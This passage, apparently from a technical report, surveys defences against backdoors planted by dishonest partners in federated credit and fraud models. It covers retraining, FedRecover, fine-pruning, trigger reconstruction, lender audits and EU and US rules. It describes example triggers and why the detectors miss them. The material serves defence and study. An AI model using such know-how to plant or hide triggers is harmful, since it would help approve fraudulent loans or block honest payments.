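| Recovery from stored updates | The attacker's identity and all banks' past updates | An archive that may reveal customer information |
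| Unlearning one bank's contribution | The attacker's identity and, usually, a training design that allows for removal | Less shared learning, if the banks train in separate groups |
| Fine-tuning | Clean records | Some accuracy |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | Clean records | Some accuracy, and no clear point at which to stop |
| Reconstructing the trigger | Clean records | A search for each possible target label, and some accuracy |

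### Retraining and recovery

Retraining from scratch is the most reliable repair if the consortium has identified every attacker. The nine remaining banks start from a new model, so nothing the expelled bank sent can affect the result. But they also lose what the old model learned from that bank's honest records, such as frauds that only its customers had encountered.

Going back to a version of the model from before the attack would take less computation, but Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that the coordinator doesn't know in which round the attack began.

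Subtracting the expelled bank's past updates doesn't work well either, because the honest banks have since responded to them. Suppose honest training would have left a parameter at 0.50, and the attacker pushes it to 0.53. Over the next few rounds, the honest banks bring it back to 0.51. If the coordinator then subtracts the attacker's 0.03, the parameter ends up at 0.48, which is farther from the right value than before.

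FedRecover repeats the whole training run, but the coordinator estimates most of the honest updates instead of asking for them. To make this possible, it stores the shared model and every bank's update in each round of the original training. During recovery, it takes the update u_i that bank i sent in the same round and adjusts it for the difference between the recovered model ŵ and the original model w:

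û_i = u_i + H_i (ŵ − w)

H_i describes how bank i's update changes when the model changes. The coordinator can't easily calculate H_i exactly, so it approximates it from past models and updates. Suppose a bank sent an update of +0.02 when a parameter was 0.50, and H_i is −0.5. If the parameter is 0.46 in the recovered model, the estimated update is 0.02 + (−0.5)(−0.04) = +0.04. The update is larger because the parameter is farther below the value that suits the bank's data.

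Errors in these estimates can build up, so the coordinator asks for real updates in the first few rounds, at regular intervals after that, and in the last few rounds. It also asks a bank for a real update whenever any number in its estimate is unusually large.

In a test on handwritten digits, 40 malicious participants planted a backdoor that succeeded 100% of the time, even though the coordinator used a trimmed mean. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced the success rate to 1%, and both produced models with a 7% error rate on ordinary images. FedRecover saved the participants 88% of the computation and communication on average. Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the recovered model can be from a retrained one, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

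The saving matters more for phones than for banks, because ten banks can probably manage to train a fraud model twice. For a model with a million parameters, storing 500 rounds of updates from ten banks, plus the shared models, would take only about 22 gigabytes. The greater difficulty is that the coordinator must see and keep each bank's updates, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

Cao and colleagues report that FedRecover matched retraining even when the list of malicious participants contained mistakes. But if the list leaves out a second dishonest bank, that bank can plant the backdoor again during either FedRecover or retraining.

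Recovery is closely related to machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training data from a model. One unlearning method trains several models, each on a different part of the data, so that removing a record means retraining only one of them. A consortium that trained a separate model for each of five pairs of banks and let the models vote, as in the certificates that limit the number of attackers, could expel a bank by retraining one of the five models. Cao and colleagues object that this saves little retraining when the attackers are spread across several groups. Other unlearning methods need the participants' private records, which the coordinator doesn't have.

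### Fine-tuning and pruning

A consortium may know that its model has a backdoor without knowing who planted it. The simplest response is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on trusted records. Fine-pruning assumes that some neurons respond mainly to the trigger and stay inactive on ordinary records. The defender runs clean records through the model, removes the least active neurons, and then fine-tunes the rest to restore accuracy.

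The existing repair results for tabular data come from models trained on pooled data. Pleiter and colleagues tested fine-pruning on an FT-Transformer trained on the forest data, with a trigger in one column. They had to remove half the output neurons in its feed-forward layers. This cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.7%, but it also cut accuracy on clean data from 95.4% to 70.2%. Fine-tuning with 20,000 clean records, a fifth of them used for validation, brought accuracy back to 92.1%, while the attack success rate rose to 4.2%.

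Pruning started to reduce the model's accuracy before it affected the backdoor, which began to weaken only after about 20% of the neurons were removed. The same neurons probably handled both ordinary records and the trigger. Pleiter and colleagues knew the trigger, so they could keep pruning until it stopped working, but a bank that doesn't know the trigger can't check whether it still works.

Tajalli and colleagues pruned a fixed 90% of the neurons in the chosen layers, then fine-tuned the model for five passes. The table shows the success rate of their shifted-record attack before and after.

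| Dataset | FT-Transformer, before | FT-Transformer, after | SAINT, before | SAINT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 99.6% | 25.4% | 93.4% | 84.3% |
| Bank marketing | 99.9% | 23.3% | 100% | 99.96% |
| Credit card fraud | 99.98% | 0.15% | 99.9% | 91.5% |
| Forest types | 100% | 98.7% | 99.97% | 65.5% |

The FT-Transformer results for the first three datasets are better than they look, because the attack success rates seem to include records already in the target class. Those records make up 24% of the census data, 47% of the marketing data and 0.2% of the card data, so a trigger with no effect could have a success rate about as high as those measured on the repaired models, or higher. The repair did not reduce accuracy on the card data, but reduced it by about 5.5 percentage points on the marketing data.

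The same procedure failed on SAINT, even though Tajalli and colleagues also pruned its second-to-last layer. On the card data, both networks were 99.95% accurate after the procedure, so a bank testing them on ordinary transactions couldn't have told which one still had a working backdoor. The target label in this test was "fraud", so the results concern an attack that blocks honest payments.

The forest results also show how much a repair's success depends on the attack. After fine-pruning, the backdoor still worked 4.2% of the time in one study and 98.7% in the other, with the same type of network. Pleiter and colleagues changed one column and adjusted the pruning to the backdoor, whereas Tajalli and colleagues shifted the whole record and pruned a fixed share. Neither study repaired a tree model, and fine-pruning has no direct equivalent for XGBoost because trees have no neurons to prune.

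Routine retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor if the poisoned records are still in the data. Tajalli and colleagues changed the values of some columns to imitate a shift in the population, then retrained from scratch on a training set that apparently still contained the poisoned records. On the census data, the attack's success rate fell to 19.4% for TabNet but was still 99.4% for SAINT. Tajalli and colleagues suggest scheduled retraining as a possible way to remove triggers over time, but the SAINT result is a strong reason not to rely on it.

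### Reconstructing the trigger

If the defender could find the trigger, it could add it to clean records, keep their correct labels, and train the model to ignore it. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed a way to search for triggers in image models. For each possible target label t, the search looks for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to almost any record:

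min over m, p: Σ ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁

where x′ = (1 − m) ⊗ x + m ⊗ p

The sum covers clean records from every class except t. The mask m marks which values in a record to keep (0) or replace (1), and the pattern p contains the new values. The symbol ⊗ again means multiplying number by number. The first term is small when the model gives the changed records label t. The second term adds up the mask, so it is small when the change affects only a few values, and λ sets the weight of this term.

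The search runs once for each label. A planted trigger is a shortcut, so the mask for the real target should be much smaller than the others. Neural Cleanse measures this with an anomaly index, where s_t is the size of the mask for label t:

index_t = |s_t − median(s)| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The method reports a backdoor if a label with an unusually small mask has an index above 2.

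This test can't work for a model with two labels, such as "fraud" and "legitimate". If the mask sizes are 1 and 3, the median is 2 and both sizes are 1 away from it, so the MAD is 1 and the index is 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. If they are 1 and 50, both sizes are 24.5 away from the median, so the MAD is 24.5 and the index is again 0.67. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) proves that this always happens, so Neural Cleanse would pass every two-class model as clean.

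The proof changes the meaning of another result from Tajalli and colleagues, who adapted Neural Cleanse to tabular data, found every index below 2, and took this as a sign that their attack is stealthy. But four of their five datasets have two classes, and 11 of the 12 backdoored models trained on those datasets scored between 0.66 and 0.68, as the arithmetic requires. The only informative test is on the forest data, which has seven classes. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all three networks there, and the highest score, 1.91, belonged to a clean model.

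*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) proposes a different statistic for two-class models. The statistic measures how often a small change that flips the model's decision on one record also flips its decision on another. A value above 1/2 for either class indicates a backdoor. The method doesn't need many classes to compare, but the tests used images.

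A lender could also skip detection, reconstruct a trigger for each of the two labels, and train the model to resist both. The search time is proportional to the number of classes, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), so searching two labels would take little time. However, the search may find something other than the attacker's trigger.

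*Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that, even with images, Neural Cleanse can find a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody attacked. In one case, the "trigger" it found for "airplane" looked like an airplane. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) reports that the method also missed attacks whose trigger worked on only one class of records. In a model with nine loan statuses, a trigger that affected only "charged off" loans would be such an attack.

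### Searching columns instead of pixels

In a loan or transaction record, the mask specifies which columns to change and the pattern gives their new values. For the afternoon rent payment trigger, the correct mask would cover amount, time and reference, with a pattern such as 750, 14:20 and "rent". This mask has size 3.

The search might never reach that answer. If the model has learned that very small transfers are rarely fraudulent, changing the amount to 5 could make most frauds pass. That mask has a size of 1, so the optimisation would tend to select it. The defender would then train the model to ignore the amount, which would damage a legitimate rule and might leave the planted one in place.

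The clean loan model relied heavily on one sub-grade value. Pleiter and colleagues conclude that a search would probably report that value instead of a real trigger spread over two columns. The two-class statistic could also raise a false alarm, because changing one influential column can flip the predictions for many records.

The search method also has to change. Neural Cleanse adjusts the mask and pattern in small steps, but categories such as "rents" and "owns outright" have no values between them, and a tree model provides no gradients. Pleiter and colleagues instead tried every value of each column in turn, including values slightly outside the normal range. This worked best when the trigger was a single column with little effect on ordinary predictions. When they used elevation, an important column in the forest data, as the trigger, values near 500 also caused the backdoored model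 to assign every record to an unrelated class.

Trying every value becomes impractical when a trigger combines values from several columns. The loan data has 68 columns, so with 20 candidate values for each, a defender would have to test 1,360 single values, about 911,000 pairs, and about 401 million combinations of three. Knowing which columns an outsider can control would shorten the search, but it wouldn't help against an insider who can edit any field.

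### Three repairs with 100 clean images

Lian and colleagues compared fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse on the same federated models. Each method used five passes of training on 100 clean photographs. The four attackers had either all used the complete trigger or used one piece each, with the pieces close together or in the corners of the image. The table shows how often the complete trigger succeeded, averaged over five runs.

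| Model and position of pieces | Trigger in training | Before repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, close together | Complete | 87.0% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-18, close together | Split | 86.4% | 86.4% | 85.9% | 11.7% |
| ResNet-18, corners | Complete | 85.7% | 86.6% | 85.9% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-18, corners | Split | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 58.4% |
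| VGG-11, close together | Complete | 81.1% | 83.2% | 83.3% | 27.7% |
| VGG-11, close together | Split | 75.4% | 80.4% | 80.2% | 19.0% |

Fine-tuning and fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by about 5 to 6 points without removing the backdoors. Neural Cleanse was the only method that weakened them, but it lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Much of that loss probably comes from training on few images, since fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy nearly as much in most cases.

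The repair did not fully remove the backdoor, even though the search for the trigger had seemed to succeed. In all 30 models, the reconstructed trigger produced the target label 99% of the time, but the real trigger still worked between 12% and 58% of the time after the repair. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) warns that removal becomes much less effective when the reconstructed trigger differs from the real one.

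With the pieces in the corners, the split trigger's success rate was 7.1 points higher than the complete trigger's before Neural Cleanse and 23.0 points higher afterward. The later gap ranged from 13.0 to 47.7 points across the five runs. Lian and colleagues don't know why. In the VGG-11 models trained on pieces, the most effective single piece had an average success rate of 23.3% after the repair, slightly higher than the complete trigger's 19.0%, so a defender should test the pieces too.

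If one transfer in a thousand is fraudulent, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing no fraud, and fine-tuning a fraud model on it could teach the model to approve every transfer. The consortium would need to add confirmed frauds to the sample. None of these studies repaired a federated model trained on loan or fraud data, so the results on pooled tabular data and federated image models are the closest available evidence.

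### Removing a partner from a vertical model

Expelling a bank leaves its backdoor in the shared model. If the lender expels the payments firm and stops accepting its embedding, nobody can activate the firm's trigger unless a colluding partner can, because the trigger reaches the top model only through that embedding. However, the lender's model also stops working without the embedding.

The top model has learned to use two embeddings together, and one of them is now missing. Suppose that for a typical applicant, the lender's embedding contributes −0.6 to the default score and the firm's contributes −1.0. The total of −1.6 gives a default probability of 17%. If the lender replaces the firm's embedding with one that contributes zero, the score rises to −0.6 and the probability to 35%. The typical applicant now seems twice as risky, and a fixed cut-off would refuse many good borrowers.

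Filling the gap with the firm's average embedding from training would correct the typical score, but individual scores would still be wrong. Because the parties trained their models together, the lender's bottom model may have learned little about anything the spending data already covered. Correcting this requires retraining the lender's bottom model and the top model. Any other partners must also take part, because their bottom models adapted to the firm's embedding too. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat removing a party as rebuilding the system.

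A lender whose only partner was the payments firm can rebuild the model alone, since it has the labels and the application forms. The new model will probably be less accurate. In the study of bank credit default, vertical training added 0.063 to the AUC, which gives a rough idea of what a lender might lose. A replacement firm could help recover some of that loss, but the lender would first have to match customers and train with the new firm.

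Until then, the safest option is a model that uses only the lender's own data, which the lender can train in advance. As a stopgap, the lender can use the average embedding if it checks against past customers' data that the predicted risks are still about right, and it can refer borderline applicants to a credit officer. The lender can also prepare by leaving out one partner's whole embedding at random during training, so that the top model learns to decide without it. This extends embedding dropout, which BVBench tested as a defence against triggers but not as preparation for losing a partner.

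A lender that prefers to keep the firm may be able to repair the top model with UBD, but the repair would depend on the suspected firm for clean embeddings. UBD also can't stop a partner that trained honestly from later sending false embeddings. If the lender has good evidence of deliberate tampering, dropping the firm and losing some accuracy is probably better than relying on it for the repair.

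## What a lender's own checks can find

A lender needs evidence of tampering before it drops a partner. Filters on updates and checks on embeddings may supply some, but the lender can also use the controls it would apply to any model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers testing on unseen records, comparison with other models, assessment of input data, and comparison of predictions with later outcomes. These controls are better at catching honest mistakes, which usually affect many decisions, than backdoors, which affect only the few that the attacker picks.

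### Tests before the model goes live

A lender normally keeps some past applications out of training and runs the finished model on them. This test measures clean accuracy, which a backdoor may barely change. In the vertical case, the payments firm also supplies the embeddings for the test records, so it can leave the trigger out no matter how large the test set is.

A bank in the fraud consortium runs the whole model itself, and a few of its transfers will match the trigger by accident. With the afternoon rent trigger, about one transfer in five million is a fraud that matches it. The bank would need about 15 million held-out transfers for a 95% chance of including at least one such fraud, and a single missed fraud would look like an ordinary error.

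Testers can also alter the test records. Suppose an applicant controls five columns, such as loan amount and purpose, and the lender tries 20 values for each. That gives about 84,000 ways to set one, two or three of those columns. Testing them all on the records of 100 past defaulters takes about 8.4 million predictions, which is practical for a small model. If one combination gets almost every defaulter approved, the lender should investigate, although an influential column could have the same effect without any tampering. This search could find a trigger that an outside accomplice can use, but not one in the payments firm's columns.

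A lender can finish all these tests before the model makes its first real decision. If the tests miss the trigger then, they will probably miss it again if repeated a year later.

### A second opinion from the lender's own data

The lender can train a second model using only its own application forms and repayment histories. The payments firm has no influence on that model, so the lender can compare its estimates with the joint model's on every application. If the lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 15%, and its own model estimates an applicant's risk at 30% while the joint model estimates it at 4%, the firm's data has changed the decision from refusal to approval.

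This comparison is made one application at a time, so a rare trigger doesn't get lost in an average. The lender also gets the result immediately, before paying out any money. But the two models will often disagree even without tampering.

A bank in the fraud consortium can make the same comparison with a model trained only on its own transfers. It has to train that model from scratch, because a copy of the shared model would already contain the planted rule. Here, too, the two models often disagree even when there is no backdoor. In the Taiwanese project, the shared model doubled precision. If a bank's own model flags 500 accounts to catch 100 frauds, and the shared model flags 250 to catch 100, the shared model clears at least 250 accounts that the bank's own model flags.

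The approvals most worth reviewing are those the lender's own model would have refused. They will include any applicant with a poor application form who gets a loan through the trigger. This review will miss applicants with a good form and alarming spending, because the lender's own model would approve them too. In those cases the trigger hides the warning that the spending data would have given, and the lender makes the same mistake it would have made without a partner.

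With several partners, the lender would need a separate comparison model for each one, trained on everything except that partner's data. The horizontal case has no equally simple check, because averaging has already merged the banks' contributions. The consortium could leave out each of the ten banks in turn, but that would take ten more training runs.

### False alarms among 100,000 applications

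Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications, and 50 of them carry a trigger. It has a detector that catches 90% of triggered applications and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The detector catches 45 of the 50, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,950 honest applicants. The share of alerts that are real is:

(50 × 0.90) / (50 × 0.90 + 99,950 × 0.01) = 45 / 1,044.5 ≈ 4.3%

The lender therefore gets about 1,045 alerts, of which 45 are real, or one in 23. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take about 520 hours. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 2,200 honest applicants.

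The lender can improve these odds by running the detector only on applications that were approved because of the payments firm's data. Suppose there are 2,050 of these, including all 50 triggered applications. The table shows the detector's results for this group.

| Applications searched | Honest applicants wrongly flagged | False alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
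| All 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 45 | 4.3% |
| 2,050 tipped approvals | 1% | 20 | 45 | 69% |
| 2,050 tipped approvals | 5% | 100 | 45 | 31% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the second. Honest applicants in this group have spending data that contradicts their application forms, so a detector that looks for unusual combinations will flag more of them.

Even a real alert doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, because it can also come from an honest applicant whose spending data contradicts the application form. Someone has to examine the purchase records behind the embedding to tell that applicant from one whose data contains the trigger.

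### Verifying the input fields

Range checks and document checks can stop triggers that depend on impossible or false values. Range checks work immediately, and document checks usually finish before the lender pays out the loan.

Neither check can stop a trigger made entirely of true values, such as the one based on an applicant's number of mortgages. Verification still helps because it limits an outside accomplice to columns they can set truthfully, which makes the search through altered test records more useful.

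The lender can't verify spending columns it never sees, but it could have an auditor compare the payments firm's data with bank statements from a sample of applicants. If the auditor checked 500 of the 100,000 applications at random, it would have about a 22% chance of including at least one of the 50 triggered ones. A 95% chance would take about 5,800 checks, or only about 120 if the auditor sampled just from the 2,050 tipped approvals. The auditor would also have to recalculate the embeddings to find a trigger in them.

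### Waiting for defaults and fraud reports

Borrowers who got loans through a trigger may eventually default, but their defaults are hard to detect in the lender's total. A lender that approves 60,000 applications and expects 5% to default would see about 3,000 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 53. If 50 of those borrowers used the trigger and all of them default, they add about 47 to the expected total, which is less than one standard deviation.

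The same losses stand out more among the 2,050 tipped approvals. If 8% of these borrowers normally default, the lender expects 164 defaults, with a standard deviation of 12. Fifty defaults from triggered loans would bring the total to about 210, nearly four standard deviations above the expected number. If only half of the triggered borrowers default, the total is about 185, which could easily be chance.

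These calculations treat defaults as independent, but defaults rise together in a recession. The lender should therefore compare tipped approvals with other loans from the same months. Excess defaults among the tipped approvals could also mean that the spending data has become less predictive, so they justify investigating the partner but do not prove an attack.

This check is slow. If the first payment is due after a month and the lender counts a loan as defaulted when a payment is 90 days late, a borrower who never pays appears in the figures about four months after taking out the loan. If the 50 loans are spread evenly over a year, only about eight will count as defaults six months after the year begins, and the last will do so after 16 months. An attacker could delay discovery further by making a few payments first.

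A bank can learn of fraud sooner, because a victim may notice missing money and complain. But if nobody reports the fraud, the bank is likely to record the transfer as legitimate. The next round of training then includes another example that supports the planted rule.

Later outcomes are least useful when a backdoor rejects good borrowers. A refused applicant has no repayment record with the lender, so the loss figures don't show the mistake. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants the model would refuse, but it would lose money on some of them, and a rare trigger would probably not appear in the sample. Wrongly blocked payments are easier to discover because customers usually complain.

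### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest requirements for permitted systems to those it classifies as high-risk. *Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, but excludes those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The lender's credit model is therefore normally high-risk and the ten banks' fraud model normally isn't, although the same kind of attack threatens both.

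The category covers the scoring of people, so a model that scores only companies falls outside it. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page also excludes systems that only monitor credit exposure after a loan has been granted. A model trained on the LOAN benchmark with its latest payment columns would be closer to such monitoring than to credit scoring. The category does cover a score that a credit agency produces and passes to a lender, even though the lender makes the decision.

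The fraud exception covers only systems whose main intended use is fraud detection, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. Banks probably couldn't rely on it for a model designed equally to catch fraud and to judge whether applicants can repay. The draft guidelines came out in May 2026, and the consultation on them ran until 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*.

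McCann FitzGerald adds that anti-money-laundering systems don't benefit from the exception. Even so, they normally fall outside the high-risk list unless their intended purpose also includes evaluating creditworthiness, according to another legal analysis on Mondaq.

For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data. It also covers model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Those inputs seem to include false embeddings sent by a partner that trained honestly earlier.

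Two parts of Article 15 fit federated learning poorly. The article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but the payments firm has a contract and permission to take part. A lender could argue that the firm isn't such a party, although falsifying data would exceed its permission. The sentence on data poisoning doesn't repeat this phrase, so it could be read to cover authorised participants too. The article also describes model poisoning as an attack on "pre-trained components used in training", whereas researchers use the term for manipulated updates too. It is unclear whether an update sent during joint training counts as a pre-trained component.

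Article 15 also requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy. A backdoored model could meet the declared figure, because accuracy would normally be measured on records without the trigger. The backup plans the article suggests are more useful here, since a model trained on the lender's own data could serve as one.

None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use before that date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Separate rules apply to public authorities. The amended article doesn't specify whether adding a data partner or retraining with a new one counts as a significant change.

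Delayed technical standards were one reason for the postponement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared. The others were still in development, so lenders don't yet have a harmonised standard for testing resistance to poisoning.

### US guidance on model risk

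On 17 April 2026, three US federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The OCC issued the new guidance to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, which would include the credit and fraud models in both running examples.

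The guidance isn't legally binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The guidance doesn't mention data poisoning.

Several of the Federal Reserve's recommendations would still help. It advises a bank that buys data or a complete model to monitor its performance, compare its output with real outcomes and try to understand how the supplier developed it. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data or methods. In vertical training, the payments firm withholds its records by design, so the lender would need an outside auditor to examine them.

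The guidance also recommends assessing risks across several models that rely on the same data or methods. This applies to a fraud consortium, because one poisoned model could fail at all ten banks at once, and banks reviewing it separately would miss the shared cause. The agencies may add more detail later, as KPMG (2026) reports that they plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

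### Evidence from deployed systems

Xie, Chen, Bai and their colleagues tested their attacks on research datasets. Their experiments show what an attacker could do, but not whether anyone has planted a backdoor in a working federated credit or fraud model.

An absence of publicly reported attacks would be weak evidence that the systems are safe. A lender that finds a group of bad loans may record them as ordinary credit losses or application fraud without suspecting the model. A bank that does suspect its partner has commercial and legal reasons to settle the matter privately. There have also been few systems to attack, since several of the banking projects are still in trials.

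A lender would need to reproduce a backdoor to confirm it. It could take the pattern that the suspicious loans share, add it to the records or stored embeddings of other defaulters, and count how many the joint model approves. It would then repeat the test on a second model trained without the suspected partner's influence. If the trigger is in an embedding, the lender would have to train this second model with a verified copy of the partner's data, because its own model doesn't accept embeddings. A planted pattern should work much better on the joint model than on the second one.

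The lender can do this only if it has kept the embedding and model version behind each decision. Since the last defaults in the example take 16 months to appear, it would need to keep them for at least that long.
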